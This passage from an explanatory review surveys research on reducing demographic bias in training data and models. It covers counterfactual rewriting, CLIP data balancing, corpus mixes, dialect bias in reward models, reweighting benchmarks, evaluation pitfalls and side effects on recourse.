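| Swapping and rewriting | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Plain swapping removed little of BERT's stereotyping and lowered its fluency by more than 11 points. Rewriting recovered most of the fluency, but both models still scored the stereotype higher in more than 56% of cases.

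The newest model tested was Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024. Its bias toward stereotypes fell during the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off, and rewriting again preserved more fluency than plain swapping. The benefit was smaller in practical tasks. When Parihar and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 to predict occupations from biographies, rewriting and plain swapping left about the same gap in true positive rates between men and women.

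The filter may also work against the correction, because it removes the sentences the model is least certain about. If the model has learned to associate engineers with men, those might include sentences about female engineers.

### How often a group appears and what it appears with

A collection of photographs can be unbalanced in two ways. One group can appear more often than another, or a trait can be more common in one group's pictures. A collection with 800 pictures of men and 200 of women, where 10% of each show a pilot, has only the first imbalance. A collection with 500 pictures of each sex, including 80 male pilots and 20 female ones, has only the second, because 16% of the men are pilots but only 4% of the women.

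In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied both imbalances. They call the first representation bias and the second association bias. By representation bias they mean only unequal numbers, whether or not the model works worse for anyone. CLIP is a type of model with one network for images and another for text. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the model can sort pictures by any description a user types.

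Their correction gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. For two groups, it chooses the weights so that these averages are both close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) and average of q × (s − π) × y.

Here s is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, π is the share of men the developer wants, and y is 1 if the example shows a given occupation. The first condition sets how often men appear, and the second sets how often they appear with the occupation. Suppose 1,000 pictures consist of 60 male pilots, 30 female pilots, 340 other men, 270 other women and 300 scenes without people. With π at one half, the developer can satisfy both conditions among the pictures of people by keeping half of the male pilots, 79% of the other men and everything else. This discards 100 pictures, all of men.

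Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights, these weights can handle many overlapping groups and labels at once. The algorithm updates its settings one example at a time, which makes it practical for web-sized collections. Software has to infer each person's sex and occupation from the picture and caption, so its errors carry over into the weights.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image–caption pairs. They checked whether each model leaned towards "man" or "woman" on 8,000 general pictures, where it should usually have no preference. Balancing the training data reduced this preference, even if the model was trained on balanced data only in the last tenth of training. Associations between sex and occupation changed more slowly. The change depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and it made little difference whether that part came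 first or last. A developer who inherits a trained model can therefore quickly correct its default guess about sex, but correcting its stereotypes about jobs takes more training on balanced data.

Balancing made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, probably because it removes pictures of people, as in the example above. Few pictures in object recognition tests show people, but more than 40% of those in one of the matching tests do.

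A second experiment used a newer variant, SigLIP, and ten billion examples from which the researchers had removed badly matched captions. They showed the model one man and one woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. The table gives the largest difference, across occupations, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
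|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, the model went from choosing the favoured sex about 69% of the time to 65%. Between 72% and 88% of the gap remained. Quality did not suffer this time. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the right caption was among the model's top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%.

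### Why equal counts can leave an association

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that their results are similar to earlier findings on image classifiers. In 2019, Tianlu Wang and others found that a classifier could amplify the link between sex and a label even when the label appeared equally often with men and women.

The likely cause is something in the pictures that the developer did not balance. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. A developer can balance the pictures of pilots so that half show women, but cockpits look like machines, and elsewhere in the collection machines may appear mostly with men. Suppose 80% of the people pictured with machines are men, and the pilot's face is hidden in half of the cockpit pictures. If the model identifies sex correctly when it sees a face and otherwise guesses "man" 80% of the time because of the machinery, it will call 0.5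 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65% of pilots men, even though the training data for pilots were exactly balanced.

An obvious response is to balance proxies such as machinery too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked a language model for a list of proxies, which included "computer" and "briefcase", and removed their correlation with sex in the training data. The models became more neutral about pictures that gave no evidence of sex, but their associations between sex and occupation were worse than when the proxies were left out of the balancing. They suspect that the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once and sacrificed some balance in occupations to improve balance elsewhere.

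### Changing the pre-training mix

Developers can change which sources go into a text corpus. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 language models that had the same size and settings but different training data. Removing Reddit data brought the models' gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs bias score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

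Mixing two corpora had no consistent effect either. Models trained on only Dolma or only DCLM-Baseline preferred the stereotype in 61.0% and 61.9% of StereoSet cases. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the text from DCLM-Baseline, the figures were 61.8%, 61.4% and 63.5%. Much of this variation could be chance. Among smaller models that differed only in their random seed, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so the scores of five such models would typically span about two points, compared with 2.5 here. The experiment does not show developers how to build a less biased corpus, and since all the sources were mainly English, it did not test the effect of adding other languages.

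*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified the political leaning of samples from the training data of three open model families. About 5% of pre-training documents took a political side, and left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In post-training data, the ratio rose to between 4.5 and 6.3. In a check against human judgements, the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so it probably did not create the skew.

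Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The two correlated strongly (r = 0.88), and most models already showed this match before later training. But the researchers did not change the data to test whether the answers would change too. Switching to another large web corpus might not help, because the stances in the pre-training datasets were very similar even though the researchers had chosen the datasets to avoid overlap. Anyone who deliberately balanced the data would also have to decide what balance means, since equal numbers of documents for and against a policy would not match public opinion unless the public were evenly split.

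Dialects are so rare in these corpora that a moderate change in the mix would have little effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because filters discard it. Doubling even the higher share would leave it below 0.4%.

### What later training removes

After fine-tuning a language model on example answers, developers usually train it on preferences, which are pairs of answers with a judgement about which is better. Either stage could in principle undo what the model learned from the corpus.

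To separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning data, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own examples and on the other's. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Community-made versions of two other models gave the same result. Most of these biases are errors of reasoning, though the list includes stereotyping. Because OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture as well as pre-training corpus, the experiment shows that the pre-trained model matters more than the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show that the pre-training text is the reason.

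Yahia and colleagues instead examined the models' internal states. They gave a model the sentence about lazy people in Italy and added noise to its internal representation of "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original states one at a time to see which brought the preference back. States taken from the model before later training restored the preference in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own states did, and the finished model's states worked about as well in the earlier model. This suggests that later training left the stereotype stored in much the same form. The strength of the preference changed modestly and in different directions. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

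Yahia and colleagues studied general-purpose training and did not test training aimed at stereotypes, so their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that effective correction has to happen during pre-training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested such targeted training on Llama3-8B. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences rarely brought the preference for stereotypes below 50%. Preference training kept lowering it and, without careful control, reversed the bias. Training after pre-training can therefore change the measured preference, but a developer has to stop at the right moment, which may differ for each kind of stereotype.

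Ordinary later training can also change how often a group appears without changing what it is associated with. Gadhia and colleagues measured a 3.14-fold rise in the odds that a worker invented by OLMo 3 would be female. Most of that rise came from fine-tuning, which alone multiplied the odds by 2.31. But large differences between occupations remained. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds of a woman across all stages were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

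For the first OLMo model, Thaler and colleagues found a possible reason for the increase in women. In the preference data, the preferred answers had a smaller surplus of male words (12.8%) than the rejected answers (20.4%), so training may have steered the model away from male defaults. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise models attributed to people but hardly changed how they ranked demographic groups.

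### What later training hides or restores

A model may learn to avoid open prejudice and still react to indirect signs of race. In 2024, Hofmann and others found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but judged people harshly when only their dialect suggested it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference training causes or cures this difference. They used tweets in African American English, each with a version in Standard American English that meant the same, and asked the model to complete a description of the speaker. For each trait, such as "lazy" or "brilliant", they calculated

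association = average of log [ P(trait | African American version) / P(trait | Standard version) ].

A positive score means the model links the trait more with African American English. If dialect made no difference, every trait would score zero.

Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, using data meant to make models helpful and harmless. Associations with explicit names for racial groups shifted noticeably. Associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern under all three methods, and a test with another model, Mistral, gave a similar result. Fine-tuning the model on example answers before preference training made its associations even harder to change.

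They also tested whether a shortage of African American English was the cause by having GPT-3.5 Turbo translate the preference data into the dialect. Training on the translations raised the average trait's association with African American English by 0.157, compared with 0.175 for the untranslated data, and the overall pattern persisted. This is weak evidence against adding dialect to the pre-training corpus, because the translations were used after pre-training, were few compared with that corpus, and may not have resembled the way people write.

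Preference training can introduce new bias. It often relies on a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to score new answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models agreed with people about 4% less often on texts in African American English than on texts in white mainstream English. The models often gave the dialect lower scores, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. A developer who had added African American English text to the corpus could lose part of the benefit during preference training.

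The choice of human raters also affects a model's output. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that models trained on women's ratings of toxic language produced slightly less of it than models trained on men's ratings. The ratings did not affect the models' emotional awareness, so a more representative panel of raters probably corrects only the qualities it rates.

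### Generated text and its generator

If the web lacks balanced text, a developer can use a language model to generate some. This can fill gaps in a corpus, much as generated records can add examples of a small group to an ordinary dataset. But the model learned from the same web, so its text may repeat the same biases.

Generating text with a base model would worsen the imbalance, as OLMo did when it widened the split between the sexes from 75/25 in its corpus to 85/15 in its output. If a developer trained a second model only on text generated by OLMo, and the odds grew by the same factor, the split would be about 91/9. Mixing OLMo's text with an equal amount of the original corpus would still give training data split 80/20, which is further from balance than the corpus alone.

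A finished chat model has a different skew from its base model. If women make up half of the artists and 5% of the carpenters in a base model's output, multiplying the odds by 3.14, as in OLMo 3, raises those shares to 76% and 14%. A corpus written by the finished model would contain many more women, but a model trained on it would still learn to associate carpenters with men.

By specifying each person's sex in the prompt, a developer can generate equal numbers of stories about men and women, such as 1,000 about male carpenters and 1,000 about female ones. The stories may still differ in content, which a count of men and women would not detect. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's sex, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men. Later training made the stories about men much more varied (by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations) but had little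 effect on the variety of those about women, so the stories about men became the more varied group. The stories about women lost less of their positive tone, though.

A generator is safest when used for narrow tasks, such as rewriting sentences in which a program has already swapped the gendered words. Before adding the results to the training data, the developer can count how often each occupation and description appears with each group, and have people check a sample for false statements.

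## Checking the result and comparing the methods

A balanced training file does not guarantee balanced predictions, so a developer has to test the model that results from the correction. A sound check goes like this:

1. Split the records into a training part and a test part, and correct only the training part.
2. Train one model on the corrected records and another on the original ones.
3. Run both models on the same unaltered test records.
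4. Repeat with new random splits.
5. For every group, report the number of test records, the selection rate, and the true and false positive rates, before and after the correction.
6. Do the same for combinations of groups, and for sensitive attributes that the correction did not target.
7. Repeat the comparison once the model is in use.

If a developer relabels the whole file before splitting it, the groups will have equal base rates in the test part too, and a model that reproduces the altered labels will look accurate and fair. The developer should use only the training part to estimate anything the correction needs, such as the weights or the ranking used in relabelling. A feature repair must also transform future applicants' features, so the developer fits it on the training records and applies it to the test features without changing the test labels. Post-processing needs a third part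 for choosing cutoffs. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) used 60% of its records for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

The test set should keep the natural proportions of groups and labels. Suppose a model approves 80% of the people who deserve it and 10% of those who don't, for both men and women. If half of each sex in the test set deserve approval, the model approves 45% of each, so there is no gap. With the base rates of the US census data (31% for men and 11.3% for women), the same model approves 32% of men and 18% of women.

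*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with language models that classified census records using examples in the prompt. It tested eight ways of choosing these examples to reduce bias. The average gap in selection rates was about 5 points on test sets balanced by group and label, but about 13 points on randomly drawn ones. Earlier studies that reported promising results for such methods had used balanced test sets.

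Results from a single split can also be misleading. Friedler and others compared methods in 2019 and found that results were sensitive to the random split and to how researchers had prepared the data. Both models should use the same splits, so that an unusual split affects them equally. But with 50 minority records, even a hundred splits reuse the same 50 people, so the variation between splits understates the uncertainty about future applicants.

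Once a model is in use, developers can check it by comparing its decisions with outcomes as they arrive, though true positive rates among selected people can hide a gap in the whole population. Before release, they can at least test it on the newest records. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) examines opioid treatment in the United States from 2015 to 2019, then repeats the analysis on records from 2020 to 2023 and finds similar gaps. The later analysis used newly trained models, so it shows that the problem persisted but not that an old correction would have kept working.

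### When the test labels are prejudiced

If prejudice shaped the labels, unaltered test data contain the same prejudice. Suppose a test set includes 1,000 women, 500 of them able, but raters called only 300 of the able women suitable. Model A reproduces the raters' labels exactly. Model B, trained on corrected data, accepts 90% of the able women and 10% of the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
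| Accuracy against the raters' labels | 100% | 74% |
| Accuracy against true ability | 80% | 90% |
| True positive rate against the raters' labels | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate against true ability | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy on the recorded labels favours the wrong model, because it counts 180 of model B's correct acceptances as mistakes. The true positive rate on the recorded labels is right for model B, because its acceptances don't depend on which able women the raters marked down, but it is far too high for model A.

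The best remedy is to have independent assessors judge the test records again without seeing each person's group or old label. To compare two models, they need to judge only the people on whom the models disagree, here 260 women. Model B classifies 180 of them correctly and model A the other 80, so model B makes 100 fewer mistakes per 1,000 women, the 10-point difference in the table. The method fails if the new assessors share the old prejudice, so a later factual outcome is better where one exists.

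Researchers can also inject bias into data whose labels they trust. They damage a copy of the training labels, apply the correction, and test on the clean labels. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) expresses the damage as

P(recorded label = i | fair label = j, group), with i ≠ j,

which is the chance that a fair label gets flipped in each group. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) flipped 20% or 40% of labels, either in both groups or in only one, and repeated the test over ten random shuffles. It tuned its methods on records that were still biased, as a developer without clean labels would have to.

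Wick, Panda and Tristan ran a well-known test of this kind in 2019. They added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias, scored models on both fair and biased data, and argued that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. Favier and colleagues reviewed the results and note that reweighting dealt with selection bias but not label bias.

The likely reason is that reweighting multiplies the odds for everyone in a group by the same factor. That can correct for positives missing from the data, but not for positives mislabelled as negatives. Suppose three types of applicant have true chances of being positive of 30%, 60% and 90%, and raters mislabel a third of the positives. The recorded chances are then 20%, 40% and 60%. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 restores the middle type to 60% but gives the others 36% and 77%. A lender with a 50% cutoff would still make the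 right decisions, which fits Blum and Stangl's proof that reweighting can recover the best classifier. However, interest rates based on these scores would be wrong for the lowest and highest types.

Injected bias is usually simpler than real prejudice, which may not affect members of a group at random. It can also favour a method that makes the same assumptions as the test. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), for example, derives weights by assuming that the labels came from a biased agent who otherwise tried to be accurate. A test should therefore include some kinds of bias that the method was not designed for.

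### Eight methods on 44 tasks

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent test of who gains and who loses from bias correction. It uses five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. The team defined 11 problems from these datasets, eight with one sensitive attribute and three with two. They tested each problem with four types of model, which made 44 tasks, 32 of them with a single attribute. They compared eight methods that act before, during or after training, or at several stages, and averaged each result over 20 random splits.

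The "privileged" group in each task is the one that models tend to favour, such as men in the income data. Across the eight methods and 32 single-attribute tasks, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% of cases and fell in 3.1%. The privileged group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. True positive rates followed the same pattern. Larger improvements in fairness were associated with larger gains for the unprivileged group and larger losses for the privileged group.

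Reweighting was among the more consistent methods. Across the 32 tasks, it raised the unprivileged group's selection rate in 21 and never lowered it. It lowered the privileged group's rate in 22 and never raised it. The table gives the averages for reweighting over all the tasks.

| | Privileged, before | Privileged, after | Unprivileged, before | Unprivileged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48.9% | 44.6% | 34.8% | 38.5% |
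| True positive rate | 70.4% | 64.6% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 26.7% |

Reweighting reduced the average gap in selection rates from 14 points to 6 and moved the gap in true positive rates from 10 points to slightly below zero. It also harmed the privileged group more, on average, than any of the other seven methods did. FairSMOTE, which generates extra records and removes labels it classifies as biased, raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 8.1 points and lowered the privileged group's by 3.5.

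Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, but equal changes in rates can affect different numbers of people when the groups differ in size. If 300 of 900 applicants belonged to the unprivileged group, reweighting's average changes would mean 11 more approvals in that group and 26 fewer in the other. The study also reports "large" effects in many tasks, but it measures them with Cliff's delta, which reflects how consistently runs with a correction differ from runs without it, not by how much. Reweighting had a large effect on the unprivileged group's selection rate in 62.5% of tasks, although the average change was only 3.6 points.

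In the 12 tasks with two attributes, such as sex and race, the researchers ranked the four combined groups by their share of favourable labels. Reweighting raised the lowest group's selection rate in six tasks and never lowered it. The second-lowest group's rate rose in three tasks and fell in three. A developer who checked only the top and bottom groups would miss those decreases.

### Correcting only one group

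Chen and colleagues then asked whether the privileged group had to end up worse off. They tested this with MirrorFair, which trains models on the original data and on a copy with the sensitive attribute flipped, then combines their predictions. They used the combined predictions only for the unprivileged group and kept the original model's predictions for everyone else.

Compared with using MirrorFair for everybody, this approach raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. Results for the unprivileged group were unchanged in 31 tasks. Accuracy was significantly better in two tasks, worse in two and about the same in the other 28. But the gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks, because the privileged group's rate had fallen less.

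The method raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair, a difference of 100 approvals for every 10,000 applicants. An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't approve more applicants. The method also treats applicants differently according to their group when it makes a decision, which the law may forbid.

A more aggressive version gave the unprivileged group its own cutoff, chosen to match the privileged group's selection rate. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. Chen and colleagues did not try one-sided pre-processing, such as Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting. This reweighting would give each of the minority's 15 positive records in the lender's file a weight of 2.33 and leave all other weights at 1.

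### Levelling down in images and text

Tests on images and text have given less encouraging results. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and others in which corrections for image models reduced performance for every group, most of all for the privileged one. A 2023 study by Maheshwari and others covered both images and text, with several attributes at once, and found that corrections harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

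Zietlow and others suggest that very large models are the cause. Such a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and meet a fairness requirement on that data, then do worse on new data. The models in the 44-task study had an average training error of 9% after correction, and each group's results changed in the same direction on training and test data. These findings are consistent with the explanation, but the study did not test it by varying model size.

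Part of the contrast may come from what the studies measured. Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because a positive prediction is the favourable one. Accuracy counts it as a cost. Reweighting raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 5.5 points and its false positive rate by 3.8. In a group with a base rate of 11.3%, like the women in the census data, those changes would lower accuracy by

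0.887 × 3.8 − 0.113 × 5.5 = 2.7 points.

With a base rate above about 41%, the same changes would raise accuracy. Whether a correction helps a group therefore depends partly on what happens to the people it approves by mistake. An extra medical check may do them little harm, but a loan they can't repay does a great deal.

### Changes before, during and after training

Post-processing has often done well in comparisons of the three stages. In 2024, Cruz and Hardt tested thousands of models on tabular data and found that none of the methods they could evaluate beat simply adjusting cutoffs after training. They compared methods at the same level of remaining unfairness, which earlier studies had often failed to do.

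Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether corrections still work on differentially private synthetic data. These are artificial records made so that one person's data barely affect the result. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, the generator M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At 0.05, changing one record can alter the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.05. The benchmark used twelve values of ε, four datasets, three types of model and 20 random seeds, and tested every model on real records.

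To rank the stages, they gave each method a score that combines its usefulness U (accuracy or a similar measure) with its remaining gap m:

score = √[ 0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m² ].

The best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79.2%. Its score averaged 0.02 lower than pre-processing's (lower is better), roughly the improvement a model with 80% accuracy would get by narrowing its gap between groups from 15 points to 10. The ranking covers only gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. Across all methods, corrections tended to widen the difference in accuracy between groups, by 2 points on average.

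Reweighting was the most consistent of the pre-processing methods. It narrowed gaps in selection rates more than gaps in true positive rates. Feldman and colleagues' feature repair made little difference, perhaps because the benchmark prepared all data in a way that did not suit it. Learned representations came closest to parity but lost much of their accuracy, and on the reoffending data they sometimes left only one label to learn from. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing did well because it adjusts predictions instead of learning a correction from noisy records, so its lead may be smaller on ordinary data.

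The opioid study used real data and had a different result. Wang and colleagues used records of 366,825 treatment episodes to predict whether patients would drop out of outpatient treatment. They compared reweighting, a fairness constraint during training, and separate cutoffs for each group. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients, in percentage points. Without correction, Black patients had the higher rate in every model.

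| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Constraint in training | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | not tested |
| Separate cutoffs | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Separate cutoffs did best on three models but failed on the neural network, probably because its scores clustered near 0 and 1, which left little room for adjustment. Reweighting worked on all four models.

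Narrowing the gaps had drawbacks. The reported gaps and ratios for gradient boosting imply false positive rates of about 57% for Black patients and 30% for white patients before reweighting, and between 34% and 37% for both afterwards. White patients accounted for 84% of the episodes, so at these rates the total number of false alarms would rise even though the gap nearly closed. Flagged patients may also be offered help, such as reminders or counselling. The uncorrected model flagged about 79% of the Black patients who later dropped out and 56% of the white patients who did. Reweighting made these rates almost equal, so the reweighted model probably missed more of the Black patients who needed help.

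Li and colleagues compared eight conventional methods with their language models. On average, the conventional methods were more accurate and had smaller gaps. The table shows four of the conventional methods on the census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Each figure is an average over four types of model.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
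|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Correlation Tuning | Before | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | During | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Equalized odds adjustment | After | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject option | After | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

Reject option classification changes decisions near the cutoff in favour of the unprivileged group. This method and adversarial debiasing came closest to equal selection rates, but both widened the gap in true positive rates. Correlation Tuning, which changes the recorded sex of some people before training, had the smallest gap in true positive rates and lost almost no accuracy. So no stage is best on every measure, and post-processing's lead in other studies depends on their methods and criteria. Someone who only prepares the dataset also can't use post-processing.

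Pre-processing also helped when Li and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the full training data. Three methods reduced the average gaps by about 40%, and accuracy fell by just over 2%. Some of that improvement was levelling down. One method, LTDD, removes the part of each feature that a linear model can predict from the sensitive attribute. With GPT-4o-mini on the census data, LTDD cut the gap in selection rates between the sexes from 16.8 points to 1.7. But the reported scores imply that the model then selected almost no one and recognised only about 16% of high earners, down from about 65%.

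The study tested only language models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, so the comparison is little evidence of how current models would perform.

### Side effects on other attributes

Correcting for one attribute can worsen another when the people who gain weight are not typical of their group. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants of each kind:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
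|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The acceptance rate is 60% for men and 30% for women. Reweighting by sex gives each accepted woman a weight of 1.5 and makes both rates 45%. But most accepted women are white, so the gap between white and Black applicants grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 24. Calculating a separate weight for each combination of sex, race and outcome would close both gaps if every combination has enough records.

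Chen and others found this effect on real data in an earlier 2024 study of corrections for several attributes. A developer who tests only the attribute the correction targeted will miss the effect.

### Side effects on advice to refused applicants

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a refused applicant's record that would lead to approval, such as a lower debt. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the route to a better decision. Recourse can be harder for one group even when selection rates are equal, if that group's refused members need larger changes to be approved.

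Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, measured this on five financial datasets with three types of model and three ways of searching for explanations. They measured a change by its average size across all features, as a fraction of each feature's range. The extra burden on the unprivileged group is

burden = max(0, average change for the unprivileged − average change for the privileged).

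The average burden was 0.0076 without correction, 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. With 20 features, these burdens are like moving one feature by an extra 15%, 24% and 25% of its range. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting moves the cutoff into regions with few unprivileged people, but did not test this.

Preferential sampling, which copies and deletes borderline records, seemed to do better. With it, the gap in how far the suggested changes took people past the cutoff fell from 0.20 to 0.09, but the differences between methods on this measure were not statistically significant. It also overcorrected on the census data. With logistic regression, women's selection rate rose from 0.32 to 1.12 times men's, and their true positive rate from 0.93 to 1.77 times men's.

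The burden formula counts only differences that disadvantage the unprivileged group and sets all others to zero. Chance alone will therefore produce a positive average, especially in small samples. In the German credit data, the study compared 14 refused applicants from the unprivileged group with 22 from the privileged one. The study is a good reason to test recourse separately, but it doesn't establish how much harm reweighting does.

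### A few old datasets

The 44-task study, the private-data benchmark, the language-model comparison and the recourse study all used the US census income data, and three also used COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of four unrelated datasets. The 32 single-attribute tasks also came from only five datasets. The census, COMPAS and German credit data supplied eight tasks each, so a peculiarity of any one of these three could determine a quarter of the results.

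Studies that name the same dataset may use different records. The census data had 45,222 people in Chen and colleagues' study, 47,621 in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's, and 32,561 in Cavus and Yardimci's. COMPAS ranged from 5,050 to 6,172 records. Different rules for dropping records can change which method looks best, as Friedler and others warned in their 2019 comparison.

The census and German credit data date from the 1990s or earlier, and the German set has at most 1,000 records. The labels are a more serious problem. COMPAS records whether police arrested someone again, which depends on where police patrol. The health dataset in the 44-task study uses the amount of care people used as a proxy for need, which can understate the need of people with poor access to care. A method that corrected these label errors would lose accuracy on the benchmark, because accuracy is measured against the same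 labels.

These datasets can still show that an effect is possible. One clear case of a correction harming a third group is enough to justify checking for that harm. But the datasets are much less useful for ranking methods. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) argues that no general leaderboard can exist, because what counts as bias depends on the setting, and a method that suits one setting may not suit another. It also notes that researchers often compare new methods only with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

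A developer should therefore try a few candidate corrections on their own records. Poor documentation often makes the candidates harder to choose. Defrance and colleagues examined the online documentation of 20 corrections in popular software libraries. They could not find a statement of which kind of fairness reweighting aims for in AIF360, the toolkit that Angelozzi and Arcolezi used, as did Li and colleagues.
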